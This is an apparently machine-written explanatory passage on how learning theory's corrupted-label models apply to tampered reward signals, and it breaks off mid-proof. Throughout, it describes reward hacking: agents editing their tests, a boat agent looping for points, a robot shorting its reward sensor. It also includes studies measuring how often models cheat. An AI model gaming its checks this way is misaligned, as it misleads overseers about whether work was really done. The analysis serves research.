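# What the learning theory of corrupted labels says about partly tampered reward signals

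## Rewards as labels, and what it means for some of them to be false

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Whatever computes the reward can make mistakes, and sometimes the system's own behaviour causes them. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests may find that it can rewrite the tests. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from data succeeds, has exact results on how much false data a learner can tolerate. Most of these results assume that chance or an outside adversary falsified the data. It is much less clear how far they apply to rewards that the learner's own actions made false.

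### Learning from labels

The theory starts from supervised learning, where a learner gets examples with the right answers attached. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce it with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. The newcomer examines some papayas, tastes them, and writes down 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. Each papaya is a case, the 1 or 0 is its label, and the whole list is the sample. From the sample a learning algorithm produces a hypothesis, a rule that predicts a label for any papaya. The error rate of a hypothesis h is the probability that it gets a fresh papaya wrong:

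$$\text{error}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq f(x)\,]$$

Here f gives the correct label and D is the probability distribution that papayas come from. The newcomer knows neither, and can compute only the share of mistakes on the sample. A rule that memorises the papayas in the sample and predicts 0 for every other one makes no mistakes on the sample, but it may be useless at the market.

The important feature of this set-up for false labels is that the learner cannot influence D. The papayas that turn up at the market do not depend on the rule the newcomer has formed so far. If a head cold makes 6 labels in 100 false, the damage may be more or less serious, but nothing the newcomer infers from those labels will raise the rate of false ones.

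### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement learner finds out what actions are worth by taking them, rather than from a ready-made sample. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability.

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits" (*Bandits roaming Hilbert space*, 2025). In each round the learner picks one action and receives a reward. In the simplest case, each action gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The learner sees only the reward for the action it picked. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) contrasts this with full feedback, where the learner also sees the rewards that all the other actions would have given. A bandit learner gets no evidence about an action it never tries, so it sometimes has to pick actions that look second-best.

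A Markov decision process adds situations, called states. Each action brings a reward and moves the learner to another state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A bandit is the special case with a single state. The usual measure of failure in both settings is regret, which is how much less reward the learner gets than it would by always acting in the best way. If the best action gives an average reward of 0.9 and the learner spends 100 rounds on one that averages 0.6, those rounds add 30 to its regret.

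A reward is a label, as in the papaya example. The case is an action taken in a state, and the label is the number that comes back, but here the learner picks the case. *Reinforcement learning*, a chapter of MIT course notes, lists this as one of the differences from supervised learning, since the learner has some choice over what new information it seeks. Each time the policy changes, the mixture of cases changes, and the share of cases with false labels may change too.

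### True reward and observed reward

The true reward measures how well a reinforcement learning system achieves what its designer wants. The observed reward is the number the system receives, which may differ from the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds this distinction to the Markov decision process with a corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward. The function returns the true reward unchanged in ordinary states, but can return a different value in others.

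The boat example is a real case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners. This boat-racing game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The observed reward in the lagoon is high, but the true reward is zero if we assume the designers wanted the boat to finish the race.

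In the other example, which is imaginary, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reads the maximum. The observed reward in the shower is 1, whatever the true reward is.

In both the game and the robot example, the learner receives a reward that is too high and that comes back whenever it repeats the behaviour. The faults themselves are different. The game's scoring worked exactly as its programmers wrote it, and the mistake was using the score as a stand-in for winning, whereas the robot's sensor broke. That difference matters a great deal to an engineer looking for the repair, but both cases are tampering in the broad sense, which is behaviour by the learner that makes the observed reward higher than the true reward, whether or not the learner intends it.

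Reinforcement learning methods mostly tolerate noisy rewards, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Errors that fall evenly above and below the truth cancel over many trials. But the shower gives the maximum reward on every visit, so more data only makes the shower look better. The error can also be large, since a state with a true reward of zero can have the highest possible observed reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that no learner can be relied on to do well if any state's reward may be false in any way.

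### Training with a verifier

Language models that solve math problems or write programs commonly get their rewards from a verifier, which is the program, model or person that turns a response into an observed reward. For math, the verifier may be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key. For code, it is usually a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training. It is attractive because it is cheap and has a reputation for being hard to cheat.

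Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of the most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, into four steps.

1. The model writes several responses, G of them, to the same prompt.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each response with its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward, m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s (plus a tiny constant ε, which prevents division by zero). The result is the response's advantage:

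$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \varepsilon}$$

4. The program adjusts the model's parameters θ so that responses with a positive advantage become likelier and responses with a negative one less likely. With step size α, prompt x and responses y, the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes response i more probable. The advantage sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative.

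In a group of eight responses where five pass, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each pass has an advantage of about +0.77 and each fail about −1.29. If one of the five passing responses is actually wrong, its advantage is also about +0.77, and the update promotes it with the same weight as the four correct ones. None of the four steps uses the true reward. If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group changes nothing.

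A verifier with two possible verdicts can err in two ways. A false positive is a pass for a response whose true reward is 0, and a false negative is a fail for a response whose true reward is 1. The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that pass. The true positive rate is the share of good responses that pass, which is one minus the false negative rate. Rad and colleagues combine them into a single number that statisticians know as Youden's index, after a paper of 1950:

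$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1. When J = 0, good and bad responses pass equally often, so the verdicts don't help distinguish them. When J is negative, bad responses pass more often than good ones. Each of the two rates covers only good responses or only bad ones, so neither is the share of all verdicts that are wrong, which also depends on how many responses of each kind there are.

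### A coding agent that can edit its tests

In an artificial example, a coding agent receives programming tasks, and its verifier runs tests that the agent can alter. At the start of training, 60% of its attempts solve the task correctly, 39% give a wrong solution, and 1% edit the tests so that they pass. Only a correct solution has a true reward of 1.

| What the agent does | Share of attempts | True reward | Chance of passing | Wrong verdicts, as a share of all attempts |
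|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task correctly | 60% | 1 | 95% | 3.00% |
| Solves the task wrongly | 39% | 0 | 5% | 1.95% |
| Edits the tests | 1% | 0 | 100% | 1.00% |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.60 on average | 59.95% | 5.95% |

About 6% of the verdicts are wrong. Half of those are false negatives, which denied the agent reward it deserved, and edited tests account for one in six. The true positive rate is 95%. Of every 40 bad attempts (39 wrong solutions and one edit), an average of 2.95 pass, so the false positive rate is about 7.4% and J is about 0.88. The errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so the average reward is 59.95% when the true figure is 60%. The verifier is good by any of these overall measures.

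An error rate of 5% in each direction is a mild assumption, because many real checkers do worse. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in the survey by Gupta and Joshi had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model used as a checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. For code, they cite a finding that the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a model's samples that a larger test suite rejected, though inspection found only about half of those to be wrong. Some false positives are unavoidable in any case, since a finite set of tests cannot establish that a program is correct on every input. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes this about its own "error-free" baseline.

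The 5% and the 1% stand for different things. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, separates ordinary false positives, which come from incomplete or badly aimed tests, from passes that an agent gets through a shortcut such as modifying the tests or looking up the original fix. An ordinary false positive depends on a gap already in the tests, whereas an agent that edits the tests creates a gap every time.

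In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small, real counterpart to the imaginary example. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It works with two files, one containing its solution and the other, test.py, containing the check. The observed reward is 1 if test.py returns True. The true reward is 1 only if the expression equals the original target and uses the original numbers properly. A model can therefore earn the observed reward by rewriting the check or by changing the problem to one it can solve. When the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini produce worked solutions as training material, about 1.2% of the 15,599 that passed were cheats of this sort. The imaginary agent's rate is similar, at 1.7% of passes.

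A starting share of 1% would be far too low for other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's submission to copy. The starting share evidently depends heavily on the model and its instructions, and the example's 1% is near the favourable end.

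### Guarantees and impossibility results

Results in learning theory are theorems with explicit assumptions about which data may be false, and how much of it. A guarantee shows that a particular method does no worse than a stated bound in every situation the assumptions allow. An impossibility result shows that no method can do better than a stated bound in all of those situations.

A toy problem illustrates both a guarantee and a limit on what any estimate can achieve. Someone wants the average of n true rewards, each 0 or 1, but an adversary may have falsified up to a share η of them. Each false reward moves the average by 1/n, and there are at most ηn of them, so the average of the observed rewards is off by at most η. With 6% false rewards, the error is at most six percentage points. No other estimate can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the observed average is 60%. The true average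 might be 54%, if the adversary changed 6% of the rewards from 0 to 1, or 66%, if the adversary changed 6% from 1 to 0. The observed rewards are the same in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least six points in one of them.

In this toy problem, a small share of false data does a small amount of harm, and the coding agent's overall average is easily consistent with that. But training compares attempts with one another rather than using the overall average, and every reward for an attempt that edits the tests is false. The average observed reward is 0.95 for a correct solution, 0.05 for a wrong one and 1.00 for an edit, so the behaviour with the highest observed reward has a true reward of zero. Edits make up 1% of attempts at the start only because the initial policy rarely produces them, and training changes the policy. The question for the theory is whether a small share of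 false rewards still does only a small amount of harm when the learner's behaviour determines which rewards are false.

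## The standard models of corrupted labels and how they differ

Learning theorists have several exact versions of the statement "some of this data is false", and a theorem about one version may fail for another. The versions differ on four points:

- Can the corruption change the cases themselves, or only their labels?
- Is the number of false records fixed or random?
- Does whoever causes the corruption see the clean data first?
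- Can good data disappear, or can bad data only join it?

The seven models below all start from the clean setting that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. As Servedio (2025) describes it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the cases come independently from a fixed distribution D and have correct labels, as the papayas did, and the correct rule f belongs to a family that the learner knows. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner must produce a hypothesis h whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for the occasional unrepresentative sample. Unless a theorem specifies otherwise, the learner must do this for every D.

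A corruption model adds a step that can alter the sample after it is drawn and before the learner receives it. In several models, an adversary controls this step. The adversary represents the worst case, and no real opponent need exist. A guarantee that holds against an adversary also covers a faulty sensor or a careless rater, as long as the adversary could have caused the same errors.

We can compare the models using 1,000 episodes from the imaginary coding agent later in training, when it edits its tests more often. Its policy is frozen during these episodes. It solves the task in 600 episodes, gives a wrong solution in 250 and edits the tests in 150. A careful inspector rates each episode by its true reward, so the clean labels are 600 ones and 400 zeros. The corruption rate η is 0.1. In the models with an adversary, the adversary wants the learner to conclude that editing tests is good.

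### Chance picks the labels

**Random classification noise** is the mildest model. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which must be below 1/2 because at 1/2 the labels carry no information. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) illustrate the model with a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers by sight. The official has every traveller searched, but a search sometimes misses a stash or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage.

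About 100 labels in the sample flip (usually between 80 and 120), spread evenly across the episodes. Roughly 60 correct solutions get a 0, and roughly 25 wrong solutions and 15 edits get a 1.

**Class-conditional noise** has two flip rates, one for cases whose true label is 1 and one for those whose true label is 0. A verifier with steady false negative and false positive rates fits this description if its mistakes depend only on whether the response is good. Rates of 5% and 17.5% would again give about 100 flips in the sample, 30 among the good episodes and 70 among the bad ones. The verifier's J would be 0.95 − 0.175 = 0.775. About 26 edits would pass, the same proportion as for wrong solutions, because the same flip rate applies to both kinds of bad episode.

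**Massart noise** can treat them differently, up to a point. Every case x has its own flip probability η(x), which the learner does not know, and the only restriction is that η(x) never exceeds η, which is again below 1/2. This suits human raters, who find some cases harder than others. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give an equivalent description: with probability 1−η the label is correct, and with probability η an adversary controls it. With η = 0.1, an adversary that cares only about edits can leave every other label alone and flip one edit in ten. That makes 15 false labels in all, and the other 135 edits still have a 0. (The class-conditional verifier above would need a cap of 17.5%.)

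Massart noise is harder to handle than random noise at the same η, even though it produces far fewer flips here, 15 rather than 100. A 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues calls the opposite intuition fundamentally flawed. A learner can correct for random noise because it knows in advance what the noise does, on average, to each label, but it doesn't know this under Massart noise. The paper studies halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Fast algorithms for learning halfspaces under random noise date from the 1990s. Robert Sloan raised the question for Massart noise in 1988, for a simpler kind of rule, but nobody had a fast algorithm with a useful guarantee until the 2019 paper.

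### An adversary picks the labels

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning attacks by how the data points open to tampering are chosen. Under noise, a random mechanism decides which points present a "tampering opportunity", even if an adversary then decides what to do with it. In a poisoning attack, the adversary picks the points itself, within a budget.

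In **adversarial label corruption**, the adversary chooses which labels to change, up to a share η of the cases, but can't change the cases themselves. In the original version, the agnostic model, the adversary chooses a false rule g before anyone draws a sample, and g labels all the data. The rule g may disagree with f on at most a share η of the distribution. In the other version, nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the correctly labelled sample and then changes up to 100 of the 1,000 labels.

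Either way, the adversary can use all its corruptions on the edits. About 100 of them are then labeled 1 and only 50 are labeled 0, so a learner that follows the majority will conclude that editing works. This cannot happen under Massart noise, where most labels on any repeated case are true. The difference also matters for computation. When an adversary picks the labels, learning a halfspace even slightly better than guessing is intractable, according to results cited by Diakonikolas and colleagues.

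### An adversary invents cases

**Huber contamination**, from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, lets false data contain anything at all. Every data point comes from a mixture

$$D' = (1-\eta)\,D + \eta\,E$$

where the adversary chooses the distribution E. Let E consist entirely of edits with a label of 1. Of the 1,000 records, about 900 are then genuine, and these include about 135 edits with an honest 0. The other 100 are fakes. The adversary has no power over the 135.

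In the **malicious noise** model, an adversary controls each record independently with probability η and can replace it with any case and any label. The other records are genuine. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution, the records so far and the learner's internal state, but not which future records it will control. Valiant proposed the model in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed the theory in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They had in mind errors such as a teacher's occasional mistakes and equipment garbling a transmission. Such errors may be rare, but Kearns and Li argue that nobody can justify assuming they take a well-behaved form.

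The adversary gets about 100 positions in the sample by coin flip, regardless of what they contained. On average it overwrites 60 correct solutions, 25 wrong ones and 15 edits. As with Huber contamination, that leaves about 135 honest edits and 100 fakes. The adversary's only extra power over Huber contamination is that it can make each fake depend on everything that came before.

Under **nasty noise**, the adversary, rather than a coin toss, determines which records are corrupted. In *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), the adversary sees the whole clean sample, knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm, and replaces the records it chooses with records of its own making. In the original definition, the number of replacements is random, with the same binomial distribution as a count of coin tosses. Later papers often allow any number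 up to ηn, where n is the sample size.

Here the adversary can remove 100 honest edits and insert 100 fakes, leaving 50 honest records against 100 false ones. It could get the same split by changing labels, but it can also remove all evidence of an event. Suppose 40 of the wrong solutions had deleted a user's files. A nasty adversary can replace all 40 with ordinary successes, leaving the learner no sign that such episodes occur. An adversary limited to labels could mark those 40 as good, but they would still be in the data.

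### The models side by side

| Model | What may change | False records in 1,000 at η = 0.1 | Does an adversary see clean data first? | Can good data disappear? | Edits with an honest 0 / a false 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels | Random, about 100 | No adversary | True labels, at random | 135 / 15 |
| Class-conditional noise | Labels | Random, about 100 | No adversary | True labels, at random | 124 / 26 |
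| Massart noise | Labels | Random, at most about 100 | No | True labels, at rates up to η | 135 / 15 |
| Adversarial label corruption | Labels | Agnostic: random, at most about 100; nasty classification: at most 100 | Agnostic: no; nasty classification: yes | True labels of the adversary's choice | 50 / 100 |
| Huber contamination | Cases and labels | Random, about 100 | No | No, bad data only joins it | 135 / 100 |
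| Malicious noise | Cases and labels | Random, about 100 | Only earlier records | Only where the coin falls | 135 / 100 |
| Nasty noise | Cases and labels | Random, about 100, or at most 100 | Yes, all of it | Yes, records of the adversary's choice | 50 / 100 |

The last column gives averages. Those for Massart noise and the four models below it are calculated assuming that the adversary puts all its effort into the edits. The class-conditional row uses the rates of 5% and 17.5%.

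### Adding bad data and removing good data

The table runs only roughly from mild to harsh. Malicious noise lets the adversary invent cases, which adversarial label corruption does not, but it leaves the true data more intact. This is because malicious noise is additive, meaning it only puts bad data in, whereas adversarial label corruption is also subtractive, meaning it takes good data out. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) defines the two kinds of corruption separately, and nasty noise combines them. Malicious noise overwrites records but still counts as additive, because the adversary does not choose which ones are overwritten and so the remaining genuine records are still a fair sample of D. Changing a label is both additive and subtractive, since it destroys a true record and creates a false one about the same case.

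Under malicious noise, 100 fake edits outnumber the honest ones only if the clean sample held fewer than about 111 edits, because nine in ten honest edits survive. An adversary that can choose which records to relabel or replace wins the majority whenever the clean sample held fewer than 200 edits, because each fake can take the place of an honest edit. With 150 edits, the majority is therefore honest under malicious noise but false under this adversary. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reports that the best error any learner can guarantee is also lower under malicious noise than under adversarial label corruption at the same η.

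Subtractive corruption can mislead a learner without introducing any false records. If an adversary deletes 100 of the 150 edits and changes nothing else, all 900 remaining labels are correct, but editing now appears in under 6% of episodes instead of 15%. Removing data is also harder to withstand than adding it when the task is to estimate the distribution itself. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) describes a 2023 result on adversaries that must choose their corruption before the sample is drawn. Any family of distributions that is learnable from clean data stays learnable when such an adversary adds data, but some of these families become unlearnable when the adversary removes data.

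### Does seeing the sample help the adversary?

An oblivious adversary chooses its corruption before anyone draws the sample, as in Huber contamination and the agnostic model. An adaptive adversary looks at the sample first, as in nasty noise. Malicious noise falls in between. Looking first can't hurt the adversary, and it helps enormously against a badly designed algorithm. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give the example of a procedure that outputs 1 if the number of ones in the sample is a multiple of 100, and 0 otherwise. An adaptive adversary can count the ones and change a few records to get either output. An oblivious adversary can shift the expected count, but in a large sample chance still determines the last two digits.

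Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that a better algorithm removes the advantage when the corruption is additive. A learner can therefore do equally well against Huber contamination, malicious noise and the fully adaptive additive adversary, up to a polynomial increase in the amount of data. They conjectured the same for the other kinds of corruption, and Blanc and Valiant proved it in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024).

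The remedy is simple. If an algorithm needs n records to succeed against the oblivious adversary, collect a larger number m, let the adaptive adversary corrupt those, and run the algorithm on n of them picked at random. The adversary can no longer arrange a coincidence like the multiple of 100, because it does not know which records the algorithm will use. Blanc and Valiant show that it is enough to take

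$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

ε is the largest difference anyone could detect between the two situations, and d is the number of different values the adversary can give a single record (at least 2). When the adversary can only flip a label between 0 and 1, d is 2 however many kinds of case there are. The agnostic model and nasty classification noise are therefore equivalent in this sense, so one row of the table can cover both.

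The key step in the proof is to show that, after the random selection, an oblivious adversary using some randomness can do anything an adaptive one can. Suppose the sample consists of fair coin tosses and η = 1/2. An adaptive adversary can look at the tosses and make them all heads or all tails, whichever needs fewer changes. No single coin would give all heads in some samples and all tails in the rest. But an oblivious adversary can get the same effect by choosing at random, beforehand, between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

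With n = 1,000, the factor n⁴ alone is a trillion, so the theorem only shows what is possible in principle. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable, though. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many of N possible values a distribution takes, which needs on the order of √N records if an oblivious adversary deletes data and on the order of N if an adaptive one does.

The equivalence can also fail when the adversary can insert arbitrary cases. In that setting d grows with the number of possible cases, and if that number is infinite, the formula gives no guarantee. Lechner and colleagues construct a family of distributions over an infinite domain that is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds data, but unlearnable with any amount of data when an adaptive adversary does. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived. The equivalence still holds when the adversary can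 change only the 0/1 labels and not the cases themselves, and what the adversary can change then matters more than when it has to decide.

### When nasty noise is harder than malicious noise

Nasty noise is at least as hard as malicious noise at the same η, because its adversary can do everything the malicious one can. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, answered the open question of whether it is any harder. With unlimited computing time, the two models are much alike, because an exhaustive search for the rule that best fits the data reduces the error to a small multiple of η in both. The question is therefore about efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

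Nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise for a learner that has to cope with every distribution of cases. If a family of rules is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at rate η, it is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at rate η, with a somewhat larger error. The argument treats removals and additions separately. Removing a share of the cases has the same effect as drawing them from a different distribution, which this learner can already handle. It can also handle the additions because it tolerates malicious noise. The theorem of Blanc and Valiant then extends the argument to an adversary that sees the sample before corrupting it, as the nasty adversary does.

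For a learner designed for one known distribution, the gap can be as large as one likes. Pick any ratio r, say 1,000. Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a family of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at some rate η, while under nasty noise at rate η/r no efficient algorithm gets even 51% of cases right. (This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography rests on them.)

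In the construction, the rule depends on a secret key, and many of the cases each reveal one bit of an encoded version of the key. A malicious adversary cannot delete a record that shows a bit to be 1. It can add a record that shows the same bit to be 0, but the two records then contradict each other, so the learner knows the bit was tampered with, treats it as missing, and recovers the key from the other bits. A nasty adversary replaces the honest record, which leaves no contradiction. Since the encoded keys consist mostly of zeros, it can turn every 1 into a 0 with a few replacements, and the learner then sees all zeros whatever the key was.

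The family of rules is artificial, as its inventors acknowledge, and they also found a large class of algorithms for which the gap stays small. If the same case appears once with each label, the pair has no effect on the output of these algorithms. Any of them that tolerates malicious noise at rate η also tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because an adversary that can only add records needs two false ones to match the effect of a replacement, one to cancel the honest record and another to take its place.

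### The learner's output comes last

In all seven models, a sample is drawn from a distribution D and corrupted before the learner outputs a hypothesis. The stronger adversaries can tailor their false records to the learner, since the nasty adversary knows the algorithm and the malicious one also knows its internal state. But the learner's output doesn't affect which points are corrupted, the rate η or the distribution D. Blanc, Lange and colleagues mention research on adversaries that change the input distribution in response to an algorithm's earlier actions, and describe this as a notably different kind of adaptivity.

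The coding agent's ratings fit the seven models only because the example kept the agent's policy fixed and had an inspector supply true labels. In actual training, the verifier passes every edit, so the share of false labels is at least the share of edits. Edits make up 15% of this sample, above the assumed 10%, and that share grows during training.

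## What a fixed share of corrupted data permits and forbids

While the agent's policy stays frozen, the corruption rate η is fixed, and learning theorists know quite precisely how much harm a given η can do. Most of the limits come from one argument. If the adversary can make two different truths produce the same data, no amount of data or computation will let a learner tell which one holds, so any single answer it gives will be wrong under at least one of them.

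### Two truths, one set of data

The argument is easiest to work through for Huber contamination, which mixes a share η of arbitrary records into the genuine ones. Suppose the genuine records follow either P₀ or P₁, and the adversary adds fakes from E₀ in one case and from E₁ in the other. The learner receives the same data in both cases if

$$(1-\eta)P_0 + \eta E_0 = (1-\eta)P_1 + \eta E_1$$

For any event A, rearranging gives

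$$(1-\eta)\,[P_0(A) - P_1(A)] = \eta\,[E_1(A) - E_0(A)] \le \eta$$

The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all events A. The adversary can therefore produce a match only if that distance is at most η/(1−η), and in that range it always can. Under each truth, it adds the outcomes that the other truth would have produced more often. At a distance of exactly η/(1−η), this uses all of its fakes. At smaller distances it has some left over, and it makes those the same in both cases.

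For a pass-or-fail reward, the total variation distance is the difference between the two pass rates. At η = 0.1 the limit is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Suppose one action truly passes 50% of the time and another 61.1%, and a tenth of the records for each action are fake. If all the fakes for the worse action are passes, its observed rate is 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. If all the fakes for the better action are fails, its observed rate is 0.9 × 61.1%, which is also 55%. The adversary can therefore make the worse action look better when the true gap is under 11.1 points, but with a larger gap, enough data will always put the two actions in the right order.

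The data need not look suspicious, either. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) has a formula for the fakes that make one distribution over a few categories look exactly like a clean sample from another:

$$E(z) = \frac{P_1(z) - (1-\eta)\,P_0(z)}{\eta}$$

The recipe works whenever E(z) is not negative for any outcome z. With a true pass rate of 50% and a target of 55%, it gives E(pass) = 1 and E(fail) = 0, so every fake is a pass. An action with a true pass rate of 55% and no tampering would produce the same records, so no test of the records could reveal that a tenth of them are fake.

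An adversary that changes rewards, rather than adding records, can cover a larger gap. The two indistinguishable truths in the toy problem, 54% and 66%, were 2η apart. Beyond 2η, a simple test works. Pick the event on which the two candidate distributions differ most, and choose the candidate whose probability for it is closer to the observed frequency. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) bounds this test's chance of error, when corruption may move the distribution by up to η in total variation, by

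$$2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(\mathrm{TV} - 2\eta)^2\right)$$

When η = 0.1 and the task is to tell a true pass rate of 50% from one of 80%, 1,000 records bring the bound down to 1.3%, and 2,000 bring it below 0.01%. More data therefore settles the question quickly on one side of a sharp boundary and doesn't help at all on the other.

### Means and medians

Some rewards are unbounded numbers, such as points in a game, and there the ordinary average has no protection. Let the genuine scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ. With η = 0.1, fakes of 1,000 points each move the average by about 100, and bigger fakes move it further, so the worst bias is infinite. (Pass-or-fail rewards are safe from this, because a fake can't exceed 1.)

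The median does much better. The most damaging thing the adversary can do is to put all its fakes on one side, beyond the genuine scores. The median then moves to a point m above μ, where the genuine scores below it make up half of all records:

$$(1-\eta)\,\Phi(m) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\eta)}\right)$$

Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At η = 0.1 the bias is about 0.14.

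No estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. The total variation distance between two normal distributions with means δ apart is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to η/(1−η) and solving for δ/2 gives exactly the median's bias. The adversary can therefore make two means 0.28 apart look the same, so any estimate is at least 0.14 from one of them. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, trace the median's optimality to Huber's 1964 paper, which proved it for estimators that shift along with the data.

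*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives a general formula for such problems. Up to constant factors, the best achievable error is the larger of two quantities: the error that clean data would leave, and the greatest distance between two possible truths that the adversary can make indistinguishable. For the mean of n normal scores, clean data leaves an error of about 1/√n. This falls below 0.14 after about 50 records, so beyond that point corruption limits accuracy more than a shortage of data does.

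The error floor depends on what the learner can assume about the genuine data. For normally distributed data, it is proportional to η. Suppose instead that the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1, and that the adversary can replace records. If nearly a tenth of the scores are 3.16 and the rest are 0, the mean is about 0.32. An adversary with η = 0.1 can replace all the high scores with zeros, which makes the data identical to a set where every genuine score was 0. Any estimate must be off by at least about 0.16 in one of the two cases. Lowering η to 1% reduces that error only to about 0.05, because the adversary can hide rarer but larger scores, whereas the floor for normal data would fall about tenfold.

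A common remedy is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) reports that the trimmed mean's worst bias is of the best possible order for data with finite variance. The same is true for sub-Gaussian data, whose extremes are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, where the best order is η√log(1/η). For exactly normal data, the best order is η, which the trimmed mean does not achieve.

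An estimator that is robust in one dimension may be less so in many. If each record consists of 100 scores, the adversary can make its fakes extreme in all 100 at once. Each of the 100 medians then moves by 0.14, which puts the combined estimate 1.4 from the truth. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that taking medians one coordinate at a time is no longer optimal under contamination, but that Tukey's median is. A point's depth is the smallest number of records that any plane through it leaves on one side, and Tukey's median is the deepest point.

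### Why one half is the end

The median's worst bias grows faster and faster as η increases. It is 0.32 at η = 0.2, 0.57 at 0.3, 0.97 at 0.4 and 2.06 at 0.49. It becomes infinite at 0.5, which statisticians call the median's breakdown point. The mean's breakdown point is 0, because any share of fakes can move the mean as far as the adversary likes. Tukey's median in several dimensions has a breakdown point of 1/3, according to Adrover and Ruiz.

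No estimator can reliably identify the truth once half the data is corrupted. At η = 1/2, the ratio η/(1−η) equals 1, the largest value total variation distance can take, so the adversary can make any two possible truths indistinguishable. It does this by making its fakes look like genuine data from the other truth. The learner then receives two equally large sets of records, each internally consistent, and nothing in the data shows which is real. It may still be able to narrow the answer down to a short list, but not to a single entry.

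*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves that the median's error has the best possible order for every contaminated share up to one half, extending an earlier result for shares below one fifth.

### Kearns and Li's theorem

For a learner that has to produce a rule, the limit arrives much sooner than 1/2, because the adversary can concentrate its fakes on a small part of the data. Kearns and Li proved that under malicious noise, where an adversary replaces each record with probability η, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if

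$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The theorem requires only that two of the possible rules agree on some case u and disagree on another case v. In the coding example, u could be an ordinary correct solution and v an edit to the tests. The solution is good under both rules, but the edit is good under only one.

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Let v have probability ε and u have probability 1−ε. Whenever the adversary controls a record, it shows v with the wrong label. The learner then receives

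- u with its correct label, with probability (1−η)(1−ε);
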